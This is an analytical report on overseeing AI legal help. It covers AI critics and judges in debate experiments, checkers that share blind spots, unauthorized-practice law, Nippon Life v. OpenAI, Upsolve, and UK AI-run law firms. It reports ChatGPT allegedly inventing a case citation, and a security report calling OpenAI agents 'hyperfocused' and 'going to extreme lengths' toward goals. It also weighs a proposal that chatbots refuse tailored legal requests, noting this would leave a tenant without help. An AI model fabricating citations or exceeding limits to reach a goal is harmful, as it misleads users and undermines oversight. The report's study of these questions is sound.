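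Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When a panel of similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason to prefer reviewers from different companies.

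Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A second copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. Unlike in many debate experiments, neither copy had to argue against its own assessment. The researchers could check every solution by computer, so they knew when the judge had made a mistake.

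Compared with consultancy, the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions. The judge accepted a share of them that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and longer arguments added no measurable improvement.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to subjects where a computer can't check the answer, which include most of law.

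Still, the experiment suggests that an AI critic can help by giving the judge something specific to verify. Good critics did this by, for example, supplying an input that made the program fail. In the tenant's case, a critic could point out that the draft never mentions retaliation, although the court's form has a box for it. A volunteer couldn't have found that omission alone, but he can partly check the critic's claim by looking at the form and asking the tenant whether she had recently complained to the authorities.

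He will also get false alarms, because AI critics sometimes invent problems, and some objections will require a lawyer to settle.

### Errors that the checker shares

An AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft. Both may have been trained on the same outdated web page, or on too little text about local law. In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option. The models did not review each other's work in that test, but the result is a reason to worry about shared blind spots.

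Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error, and that an AI checker catches 80% of the errors in a trial. If it catches errors of every kind equally well, the share of drafts that still contain one is:

10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%

Now suppose that half of the errors are blind spots, which the checker never catches, and that it catches 80% of the other half. The 5% of drafts with blind-spot errors all get through, together with a fifth of the remaining 5%:

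5% + 5% × (1 − 0.8) = 6%

The checker now catches only 40% of all errors, and the service is three times as likely to give a tenant a flawed draft as the trial suggested. This could easily happen if the people who ran the trial had planted familiar errors, such as invented cases and wrong dates.

Adding checkers increases the difference. The table assumes that each checker catches 80% of the errors outside the blind spots, and that checkers miss those errors independently.

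| AI checkers | Flawed drafts left, no blind spots | Flawed drafts left, half of errors are shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

If the checkers share blind spots, adding more of them cannot bring the rate below 5%. Someone who assumed the checkers' errors were independent would think that three checkers had made the service more than 60 times safer than it is. This may partly explain why additional AI judges helped so little in Carro and colleagues' experiments, although the researchers did not measure shared errors directly.

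A checker that works differently can reduce the blind spots. A database lookup doesn't depend on what a language model learned, so it will catch an invented case even if every model would pass it. For errors of judgment and omission, the charity needs a lawyer to measure the blind spots. A lawyer who reads a random sample of 300 drafts after the AI check and catches every error should find about 6 flawed drafts if there are no blind spots, and about 18 if half the errors fall in blind spots.

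## Do unauthorized-practice laws cover AI legal advice?

The charity could run all of these checks and still be breaking the law. Every American state bans the *unauthorized practice of law*, which means doing legal work reserved for lawyers without a law license. If the charity's volunteer tells the tenant which defenses to raise, he may be violating the ban even if his advice is correct. If a chatbot gives her the same advice, it is much less clear who is violating the ban, if anyone.

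### Where information becomes advice

The state bans are similar, and Pierga (2026) relates them to a model rule from the American Bar Association in *GPT, Esquire*. But each state defines legal practice for itself and has its own enforcers. Federal judge Kaplan (2026) notes in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* that New York can enforce its ban through civil, criminal and contempt proceedings. Illinois treats a violation as contempt of court. In Colorado, the office that disciplines lawyers handles these cases, and in Texas and North Carolina, the state bar, an organization of lawyers, has acted against software companies. A chatbot available nationwide could face action from all of these authorities. England is more permissive because it reserves only a few kinds of legal work for authorized persons.

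Definitions of legal practice can be very broad. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's view that legal practice covers drafting court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

People who represent themselves are exempt. The tenant may write and file her own answer, even if she does it badly. Kalish points out that the exemption covers nobody else, so a friend who advised her and wrote the answer for her would be breaking the rule.

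Publishing is also allowed. New York's highest court held in 1967 that Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a guide to planning an estate without a lawyer that included sample forms and instructions, was not legal practice. According to Kaplan, only advice directed to a particular client counts as legal practice in New York. A web page that explains when tenants can raise retaliation as a defense is therefore information. But if a tenant says that she complained to the city in March and got an eviction notice in April, telling her to tick the retaliation box is advice.

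By this test, the chatbot's two pages look like advice, because it picked the defenses to fit her story. Pierga thinks a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre, the woman in Nippon's case, would probably have been practicing law. The argument relies on *Togstad*, a Minnesota decision under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice that a reasonable person would rely on. But *Togstad* is about the duties of real lawyers, so it shows only that the conversation resembled a consultation. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics specialist, takes the opposite view in Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, arguing that anyone, or anything, may give out legal information and that this is what AI does.

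### How LegalZoom won its place

In the 1990s, Texas's bar sued over software that contained legal forms and guidance, claiming that it was unauthorized practice of law. The bar won at first, but the legislature then changed the law, which now exempts software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer.

LegalZoom, which launched in 2001, put the same idea online. Customers answered questions, and the software used the answers to fill in a legal document. The company argued that this was a modern version of a self-help book. State bars opened inquiries and customers brought class actions. Markovich (2026), in *When technology & regulation clash*, objects that these suits demanded large sums without alleging specific harm to consumers. LegalZoom won some of the suits and settled others, typically by paying some claims and legal fees and agreeing not to use certain words in its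 advertising. It also added arbitration clauses to its contracts, which made new class actions harder to bring.

LegalZoom's dispute with the North Carolina State Bar ended differently because of a 2015 US Supreme Court case about dentists. The Court ruled that a licensing board controlled by members of the profession it regulates can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. LegalZoom sued the North Carolina bar partly on antitrust grounds. The two sides settled, and the state passed legislation that let LegalZoom keep operating.

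Markovich runs a trade association for companies like LegalZoom, so this account is not neutral, but the antitrust threat helps explain why bars have become reluctant to sue. A bar that sued over a chatbot could face the same accusation of protecting its members' business. An attorney general would be less open to that accusation because the office does not compete with chatbots for clients.

These disputes offer fairly little guidance on how courts will treat chatbots. Many ended in settlements or new legislation instead of a ruling on what software may do. LegalZoom's product was also easier to defend because its questions and templates, like those in a form book, existed before any customer arrived, so a lawyer could read them all in advance. That isn't possible with a chatbot, which writes a new answer for every user.

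### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, accusing it of practicing law without a license. The suit is among the first of its kind against a major AI company. The dispute began when Graciela Dela Torre tried to reopen a disability claim she had already settled with the insurer.

According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT drafted her motion and proposed arguing that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had received the agreement too late to know its terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she had simply changed her mind. She then added Nippon to another lawsuit. Nippon counts 21 further motions in the old case and 44 motions and similar requests in the new one.

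One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, but no such case exists at the volume and page given. When Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about a case of that name, it gave the same volume and page. This is decent evidence that ChatGPT produced the citation, though it doesn't show how much of the rest Dela Torre wrote herself.

Nippon makes three claims:

- **Tortious interference with a contract.** Nippon must show that there was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, and that the breach caused damage.
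- **Abuse of process.** This means using court procedures for an improper purpose, in this case allegedly revenge. Nippon accuses Dela Torre of the abuse and OpenAI of aiding it.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** Nippon argues that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave Dela Torre legal advice and drafted her court papers without a license.

It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that bars OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

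Nippon bases its licensing claim on the Attorney Act, a law from the 1800s under which "no person" may practice law without a license. Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls that law the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot advises customers, but Nippon did not plead it. This could matter because OpenAI could argue that the legislature would not have needed a separate law for corporations if the Attorney Act already covered them. Nippon could answer that two laws may overlap, and that "person" in a statute often includes companies.

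OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports the company's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person and doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill." OpenAI says that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her case was responsible for dealing with any bad arguments. Users also agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI argues that a system that predicts likely words cannot have the knowledge or intent required for the other claims.

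Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It argues that OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cites legal scholars who argue that AI agents behave in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough, and that the AI would have to desire the result. Nippon has since pointed to OpenAI's report on a security incident, which described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and "going to extreme lengths" to reach it.

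Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by calling ChatGPT useful for legal work while denying that it can give legal advice. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a tool such as a calculator can be useful without intending anything. But OpenAI's models correctly answer a good share of the questions on Legal Research Bench, which makes it hard to believe that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge.

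The argument about intent matters most for the claims of interference and abuse of process, where OpenAI seems to have the stronger case. Monitoring software that scans millions of chats does not obviously give the company knowledge of one woman's settlement. Knowing that people use ChatGPT for legal help is also different from wanting one of them to break a contract. The argument helps OpenAI much less on the licensing claim, because the part of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes does not mention intent. That claim depends on who counts as a person and what counts as practicing law.

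Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff. Licensing laws are supposed to protect people who receive legal advice, but Nippon was opposing the person who received it. Dela Torre has not sued OpenAI in this case, and Nippon's requests include an order to stop ChatGPT from helping her.

Another reading is that the product was badly designed. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, by the lawyer Eran Kahana, argues that a legal AI system needs a built-in threshold between information and legal practice, whatever its accuracy or disclaimers. On this view, OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse requests that cross that threshold. OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025, to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but a change in terms does not make the model refuse.

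The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026. A dismissal might be based on Nippon's choice of statute, and would then leave open whether the 1917 law covers chatbots.

### Trained volunteers without a license

*Upsolve v. James* concerns advice from people rather than AI, but it has gone much further in court. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to help people sued by debt collectors. It alleges that 70% to 90% of these cases in New York end in default, often because the defendant never responds. New York has a one-page answer form with boxes for common defenses. Upsolve's volunteers would advise people for free on whether to file it and which boxes to tick.

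The program limited volunteers to a 12-page guide that Upsolve said consumer law experts had approved. Volunteers had to tell clients that they were not lawyers and follow the bar's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If a case fell outside the guide, they could only give the client a list of other places to go for help.

Both sides agreed that this would be unauthorized practice in New York, so Upsolve argued that the First Amendment protects it. In 2022, the district court agreed in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James*, applying strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech. It issued an injunction that let the program go ahead. In September 2025, an appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the injunction. It agreed that the ban restricts speech when the state applies it to legal advice, but found that the ban does not target any topic or message. The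 ban therefore had to pass only an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

Kaplan applied the easier test on March 5, 2026, and dismissed the case. The state has an important interest in protecting people from incompetent or dishonest advice, and Kaplan considered the risk especially high when someone is facing a lawsuit. The ban is also limited. Upsolve may publish its guide, including all the advice on when to tick each box, but it may not advise individuals about their own cases. Anyone who gets a license may give that individual advice, as may law students who have finished two semesters and work under an approved legal aid program.

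Upsolve argued that its volunteers would give reliable advice. Kaplan replied that this was irrelevant, because the question is whether the ban makes sense for everyone who might give this kind of advice. Lighter training requirements might also work, but intermediate scrutiny leaves that choice to the state.

The ruling's weakest point is that Kaplan decided the case on the written complaint, without any findings on whether volunteers like Upsolve's help or harm people. Wimer (2026), writing for the law firm that represents Upsolve, reports that the program trained volunteers for years under the injunction and was successful. The results of the volunteers' cases would be better evidence than either side's predictions. On March 30, the US Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Upsolve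 has also appealed Kaplan's dismissal to the Second Circuit. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* explains that a central question in that appeal is whether the state must prove that the advice harms anyone.

### What carries over to software

Nobody in *Upsolve* disputed that the volunteers would be practicing law, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot does. It becomes relevant if a court decides that a chatbot practices law and the provider claims a right to free speech. On Kaplan's reasoning, the provider could not win by proving that the chatbot's answers are accurate, because error rates would not affect whether the state may ban the service.

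The training guide shows how little can separate information from advice. For each box on the form, it lists questions to ask the client and explains which answers mean that the client should tick it, so it is nearly a computer program. Under New York law, Upsolve may put the guide online and a debtor may follow it alone, but a volunteer may not follow it for her. A website that asked the same questions and ticked the boxes would fall somewhere in between, and *Upsolve* doesn't settle whether that would count as information or advice.

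One part of the reasoning is harder to apply to software. Kaplan stressed that people can overcome the ban by qualifying. A chatbot can't attend law school or prove its good character, so for a chatbot the ban is absolute. A provider could therefore argue that the ban goes too far. The state could reply that the provider is free to have licensed lawyers review the answers, but that would bring back the cost that kept the tenant from hiring a lawyer.

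It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is anybody's speech. If it isn't, the First Amendment would give the provider even less protection than it gave Upsolve.

### How states are responding

Legislators and regulators can act without waiting for these cases. Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted a "nonprosecution policy" in September 2025. As Berman summarizes it, the office gives low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools for unauthorized practice if lawyers supervise the developers and the developers clearly disclose that they are not lawyers. The policy is meant for people without lawyers, such as tenants in a dispute with a landlord, and expires after three years.

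A New York bill sponsored by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez would instead stop AI chatbots from giving substantive advice in law or any other licensed profession, and would let users sue over any resulting harm. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the bill cleared the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in February 2026. At that point it still needed to pass both houses and get the governor's signature.

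The bill's reported terms cover more than chatbots that pose as professionals, although people often describe it as a ban on those. A provider could not defend itself by showing that it had told users they were talking to a machine. So a provider could still be liable if its chatbot said "I am not a lawyer" and then told the tenant which defense to raise.

| | Texas | Colorado | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
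| Legal form | Exception in a statute | Enforcement policy | Bill |
| Main effect | Software is not legal practice | Prosecution of developers gets low priority | Chatbots may not give substantive legal advice, and users can sue |
| Is it enough to tell users that the tool isn't a lawyer? | Yes | No, lawyers must also supervise the developer | No |
| Status | In force since the LegalZoom era or earlier | In force, expires after three years | Cleared a Senate committee in February 2026 |

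Texas's rule is the easiest to satisfy and does the least for oversight, since a line of text doesn't help the tenant find a missing defense. Colorado's requirement could help a great deal or very little, depending on what supervision involves. A lawyer who approves a tool's questions and tests its answers would provide some real oversight at low cost per user, but one who only lets the company use their name would not.

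Colorado's policy also gives developers limited protection. It sets one office's priorities but doesn't change the law, so it probably wouldn't stop a private lawsuit like Nippon's.

### Protection or access?

The best argument for licensing laws is that people can't judge legal advice for themselves. The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1841, when it refused a court paper signed by someone's unlicensed agent. Kalish quotes the court's concern about the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." The experiments on laypeople and chatbots support this concern, since people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones.

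Lawyers have also used these laws against competitors. Markovich recounts that automobile clubs offered their members legal help in the early 1900s. Soon after the Great Depression began, the American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorized practice, and a wave of lawsuits largely ended the clubs' service. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence of harm, but it doesn't prove that the danger to clients is imaginary, because a rule can protect both clients and lawyers' incomes.

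Whether a ban protects users depends on what they would do without the chatbot. Suppose that those who can't use it either get a lawyer or do nothing and lose. Let *c* be the share of cases that end well with the chatbot's help, *L* the share that end well with a lawyer's, and *q* the share of users who would get a lawyer if the chatbot were gone. Banning the chatbot then improves the average result only if:

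*q* × *L* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *L*

If the chatbot's help works in 30% of cases and a lawyer's in 60%, the ban would help users on average only when more than half of them got a lawyer instead. If only 20 in 100 did, the ban would cut the number of good results from 30 to 12.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. For tenants and debtors, *q* is probably small, because most of them have no lawyer now. It may be higher for other users, since the plaintiffs whose complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged were not clearly poorer than the rest. Dela Torre had a lawyer, and the judge's later ruling suggests that the lawyer's advice was correct. An effective ban would probably have left her better off.

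The formula also assumes that bad help is no worse than no help, which isn't always true. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and that a litigant in Michigan had to pay $2,900. The formula also leaves out the cost to opponents, which Nippon puts at $300,000 for one user. But a person who does nothing about a debt lawsuit is nearly certain to lose it, so even mediocre help could improve the outcome a lot.

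Markovich would regulate legal services according to whether they mislead or harm people, regardless of who provides them. The Federal Trade Commission took roughly this approach to DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer." Markovich's approach would let useful services operate, but it relies on someone noticing the harm, and people usually don't notice when a legal defense has been missed.

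### Does a ban close the oversight gap?

A ban that worked perfectly would close the oversight gap by stopping AI from writing unreviewed drafts for tenants. But it wouldn't increase the number of lawyers, and the tenant would still have 10 court days to file her answer. She would have to write it herself, with no more review than the chatbot's draft would have had.

Courts could replace some of the help. Pierga describes court-run assistants for people without lawyers, including a chatbot that guides users through procedures in a federal court in New York and another project in Alaska. These assistants could tell the tenant her deadline and which form to use. If they give only legal information and not advice, they can't tell her which defense fits her case, which is what she most needs help with.

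A real ban would also miss some AI legal advice. General chatbots answer questions on any subject, and a tenant can describe her eviction without saying that she wants legal advice. Regulators could most easily enforce the ban against services that openly sell legal help, but those services have the most reason to hire lawyers, check citations and keep records. If they closed and their users moved to general chatbots, the gap in oversight would grow.

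Allowing AI legal advice under certain conditions can do more for oversight than banning it. Colorado's policy gives developers a reason to put a lawyer in charge of a tool. New York's bill would hold someone liable for harm, but only after it happened. A provider afraid of lawsuits might also stop answering legal questions.

A narrower version of Kahana's refusal might have helped Dela Torre. If someone says she signed a release and that her lawyer told her the case is closed, a chatbot could decline to draft a motion and suggest a second opinion from another lawyer. If it treated the California tenant the same way, she would be left with a blank form and advice to find a lawyer she can't afford.

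## On what terms have regulators licensed AI legal services?

If the California tenant lived in London, a company could sell her a chatbot that told her which defenses to raise without needing a license. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to carry out *reserved legal activities* without authorization, but there are only six: appearing for someone in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, handling probate papers, acting as a notary and administering oaths. Most legal advice is not on the list, although a separate law restricts immigration advice.

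The company would have to be more careful if it ran the tenant's court case, because that is conducting litigation. She could always file her own defense.

The British government presents some unlicensed services as good examples. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, in a reply to a parliamentary committee, the government named four companies that use AI to improve access to justice. Three are unregulated: the divorce service amicable, which is setting up a regulated law firm, the employment law service Valla, and Contend. Contend's AI assistant explains users' rights and options and helps them prepare legal documents, which is roughly what the tenant's chatbot did for her. The fourth, LawFairy, is regulated.

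An English company therefore doesn't need a license to give most kinds of legal advice with AI. It needs one for reserved work, and the license brings duties that unregulated competitors don't have, such as carrying insurance and answering to a professional regulator. This is an odd way to allocate oversight, because a missed defense can do as much harm in unreserved advice as in a court filing. But it allows cheap services, and it lets us see what a regulator requires when an AI company applies for a license, either voluntarily or because it wants to handle court cases.

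### Garfield.Law

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, the first law firm it had allowed to provide services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software combines AI with an expert system, which follows rules that specialists wrote about court procedure.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield works. A plumber with an unpaid bill, for example, uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old to bring and whether company records suggest the debtor is solvent. It then drafts either a polite reminder, for £2, or a formal letter threatening legal action, for £7.50. If the debtor replies, Garfield assesses the reasons given and drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, ask for a default judgment, answer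 a defense and prepare the papers for trial.

The SRA's terms deal with different kinds of error. Garfield takes no step until the client approves it. This lets the plumber catch a wrong amount or date, but he is no better than the charity's volunteer at judging whether the legal argument is right.

The software also may not propose case law. This prevents it from inventing or misdescribing cases, and it is a fairly minor limitation in debt claims, which mostly depend on what the parties agreed and whether somebody did the work. The restriction would be a much greater limitation in a dispute over an unsettled point of law, where the best argument may come from a case.

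Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect clients. These terms don't directly prevent mistakes, but they restore some of the protection a client loses when no lawyer writes the letter. The SRA also required closer monitoring during the launch.

The SRA's announcement gives no error rate that the software had to meet. Legal IT Insider's *Comment* points out that the SRA regulates the human-led firm, not the AI product. When the Law Gazette asked Garfield's chat assistant why it had become a lawyer, the assistant replied that it wasn't a lawyer and couldn't give legal advice.

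The firm decides how much a lawyer reads, within the SRA's rules. Philip Young, Garfield's founder and responsible solicitor, said at the launch that he was checking everything before it went out and would later move to "risk-based sampling," according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*. In autumn 2025, he said that a solicitor still checked each document and that he would hire more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to read.

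Garfield's low prices make sampling attractive. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* describes a television program in which a trainee solicitor, billed at £225 an hour, competed with Garfield to prepare a claim. At that rate, Garfield's £7.50 fee would cover two minutes of work. A solicitor's time costs Garfield less than a billing rate, but reading the invoice, the contract and the letter carefully would still use up much of the fee.

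In that competition, the trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 with tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which was which, preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but said the judge would have had to ask quite a few questions. One claim is little evidence, but the weakness she noticed was again omission.

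### Who read the papers in Garfield's court win?

In June 2026, Garfield announced that it had won its first trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, had claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which counterclaimed. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that she used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial. It produced the first letter, the statement of her claim, the response to the counterclaim, a questionnaire about how the court should handle the case, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the judge. After a three-hour hearing, the court awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

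Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that Garfield won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work." Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* similarly reports that no lawyer was "handling" that work. If Robbie is right, unreviewed AI work held up in a contested trial.

But Robbie's version conflicts with Young's statement a few months earlier that a solicitor checked every document before it was sent. A podcast episode, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, also introduces Young as the named solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. Most likely, software drafted the papers and a solicitor read them, and some reporters took "no lawyer wrote it" to mean "no lawyer checked it." Garfield may instead have moved by then to checking only a sample of documents. The Law Gazette notes that the judgment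 has not been published, and it might not settle the question even if it were.

So there is good evidence that AI did the drafting, but we can't confidently say that any document in the case went without a lawyer's review. Shortly before the trial, Garfield instructed a barrister, Dominic Li, who made the oral arguments and handled the cross-examination. Li called the papers "more than sufficient" for the trial. He also said that the case depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were, which makes the questioning of witnesses important. The result doesn't show how much of the win was due to Garfield's papers and how much to Li.

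Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Taquidir spent around £400 in AI fees to take the case to trial, but that figure may not include the barrister's fee.

Garfield's other results are weak evidence about accuracy. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* repeats the firm's figures of more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved. But Young says that letters threatening legal action usually lead to payment or another resolution in 70% to 80% of cases. A judge or opposing lawyer may never examine those letters. A debtor may pay because the claim is sound, or because she fears court and can't tell whether it is sound.

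That debtor may, like our tenant, have no lawyer to read what the AI wrote, but here the AI is working for the other side. The SRA's terms mainly protect Garfield's clients, and she isn't one. Young argues that Garfield is good for defendants too, because they receive properly presented claims. This is plausible when the alternative is an angry letter from a creditor without a lawyer, but making it cheaper to threaten legal action will probably also produce more threats.

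### LawFairy

LawFairy, which the SRA authorized in 2025, gives generative AI a much smaller role. It tells people which British visa or nationality route fits their situation. Its founders encoded the law as a set of decision paths, which determine the legal conclusion, and generative AI only supports the interface. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reports that an assessment costs £149 and that the service covers more than 70 routes.

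This design makes errors much easier to find and fix. The same facts always lead to the same answer, and an auditor can trace how the system reached it. If a rule is wrong, a lawyer can correct it once for everyone, and a firm that keeps records can look up every past client whose answer depended on it. With a language model, a lawyer who finds a bad answer can correct that answer but often can't tell what produced it or who else received a similar one. Updates are also safer than with a language model, because a lawyer can change one rule without affecting the others.

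This method limits the questions LawFairy can answer. Immigration law suits the method unusually well because many of its requirements are explicit, such as a minimum income. A requirement that a couple's relationship be genuine is harder to encode because an official has to weigh the evidence. LawFairy also can't answer questions that nobody has encoded, so it could not help the California tenant with her broken heating.

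As with a deadline calculator, the answer can be wrong if the facts entered are wrong. Suppose a visa applicant writes that she and her partner have lived together "on and off since 2023," and an AI interface records this as three years of living together. The service would then apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. It can reduce this risk by showing users the facts it has recorded and asking them to confirm each one, a check that laypeople can do.

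In LawFairy's first successful consumer case, a Swiss man's immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy's software identified the right one and explained why. The company then referred him to a solicitor, who found further unresolved issues before the application succeeded. Clients choose whether to pay for this second stage, so someone who can afford only the £149 may never learn about such issues.

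Both firms keep errors down by limiting the work they accept. Garfield handles one kind of claim and LawFairy one field of law, so neither offers the breadth that makes a general chatbot attractive.

### Mazur and delegated legal work

Garfield's plan to check only a sample of documents depends on what counts as conducting litigation under English law. In the leading case, *Mazur*, which did not involve AI, a senior employee of a law firm had done much of the work on a lawsuit without being authorized to conduct litigation. In 2025, the High Court ruled that an unauthorized person could support a solicitor who conducted litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision.

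This put a lot of ordinary legal work in doubt, including that of law centers, which give free advice to poor people and rely on unauthorized caseworkers. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, appealed and won on March 31, 2026. Its solicitors explain the ruling in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026).

The Court of Appeal distinguished two phrases in the Act. The "conduct of litigation" refers to tasks such as drafting a claim. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. Under the Act, only carrying on the conduct of litigation without authorization is a crime. A paralegal may therefore draft and file a claim if a solicitor properly directs the work and takes responsibility for it, because the solicitor is then carrying on the conduct of litigation.

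How much supervision this takes depends on the work. In some cases the solicitor must approve a step before the paralegal takes it. The court said that for routine work, the solicitor may only need to hold regular meetings and check a sample of the paralegal's work. It left the details to the regulators.

### Does the reasoning extend to software?

Before the appeal, Young argued that *Mazur* couldn't affect Garfield, because software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT in the Illinois case. The argument is correct but incomplete, because if the software isn't conducting the litigation, someone else must be, and the court will want to know who that is.

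The Court of Appeal's reasoning extends naturally to software in a law firm where a solicitor actually directs the work. It would be strange if a solicitor could delegate the drafting of a claim to an unqualified assistant but not to a program. Solicitors already use software for many tasks without anyone suggesting that the software is practicing law.

Problems arise when the solicitor's direction is mostly nominal. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, points out that the Act doesn't define when a system stops being a lawyer's tool and begins to run the case. If software chooses the next step, writes the claim and triggers the filing, a solicitor who merely signs may be taking the blame for a process they don't control. Datoo compares such a lawyer to a fuse, an idea much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Nominal direction is also a legal risk under *Mazur*,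 because responsibility on paper doesn't amount to direction and control.

A service with no authorized person cannot rely on the ruling. The Court of Appeal distinguished *Mazur* from two earlier cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*, in which unauthorized people had conducted litigation for people without lawyers. Whether such a helper is conducting litigation is a question of fact and degree, and depends on whether the helper takes responsibility for the tasks or only does mechanical work.

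Neither case was about AI. A tenant in London who copies a chatbot's text into her defense and files it herself is probably conducting her own case. A company would be taking a much bigger risk if its software wrote and filed the defense and dealt with the landlord's solicitors, while the tenant clicked "approve."

*Mazur* also doesn't cover work done before a court case begins. According to Young, *Baxter* established that such work is not the conduct of litigation. Garfield is accountable for its early letters because it is a regulated firm. But an unregulated company could send the same letters without a solicitor, and by Young's figures, most debt disputes end at this stage.

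### How little supervision would be enough?

The SRA published new guidance on supervision in June 2026. Under it, a solicitor can direct a case either by giving specific instructions or by setting up a defined process that refers unusual issues upward, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The second option suits software such as Garfield, which already follows a fixed sequence of steps.

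Under the guidance, for example, the SRA could accept a personal injury practice in which a solicitor supervises staff through structured workflows, management data, regular meetings and quality checks. It would not accept a solicitor with their own caseload who supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months. Taddia (2026) adds in *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* that some supervisors may need to be aware of every file. Firms may use AI to help with supervision, but an authorized individual must remain accountable.

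On this evidence, Garfield could probably check a sample of routine claims instead of reading every one, if it had a reliable way to send unusual cases to a solicitor. Counterclaims are different because answering one involves making substantive decisions and setting strategy, and the SRA warns that it may take action if an unauthorized individual does either. A cautious firm would have a solicitor read each answer to a counterclaim before it went out. This should be affordable, since Young says debtors defend only about 2% to 5% of claims.

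But the rules were designed for supervising people, and some of their assumptions fail for software. A decent paralegal who sees something odd will ask about it. Software refers a case to a solicitor only if its designers anticipated the problem or the AI detects it, and if the AI misses a defense, it can't refer the case for that reason. So the firm needs to test the referral process, for example by submitting invented cases that should be referred.

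Time is also a poor measure of how often to check software. Software can send thousands of letters in a week, so it can do more damage between two reviews than ten paralegals could. A sensible rule would set a number of documents to check as well as the number of weeks between reviews, and would restart the document count with each update.

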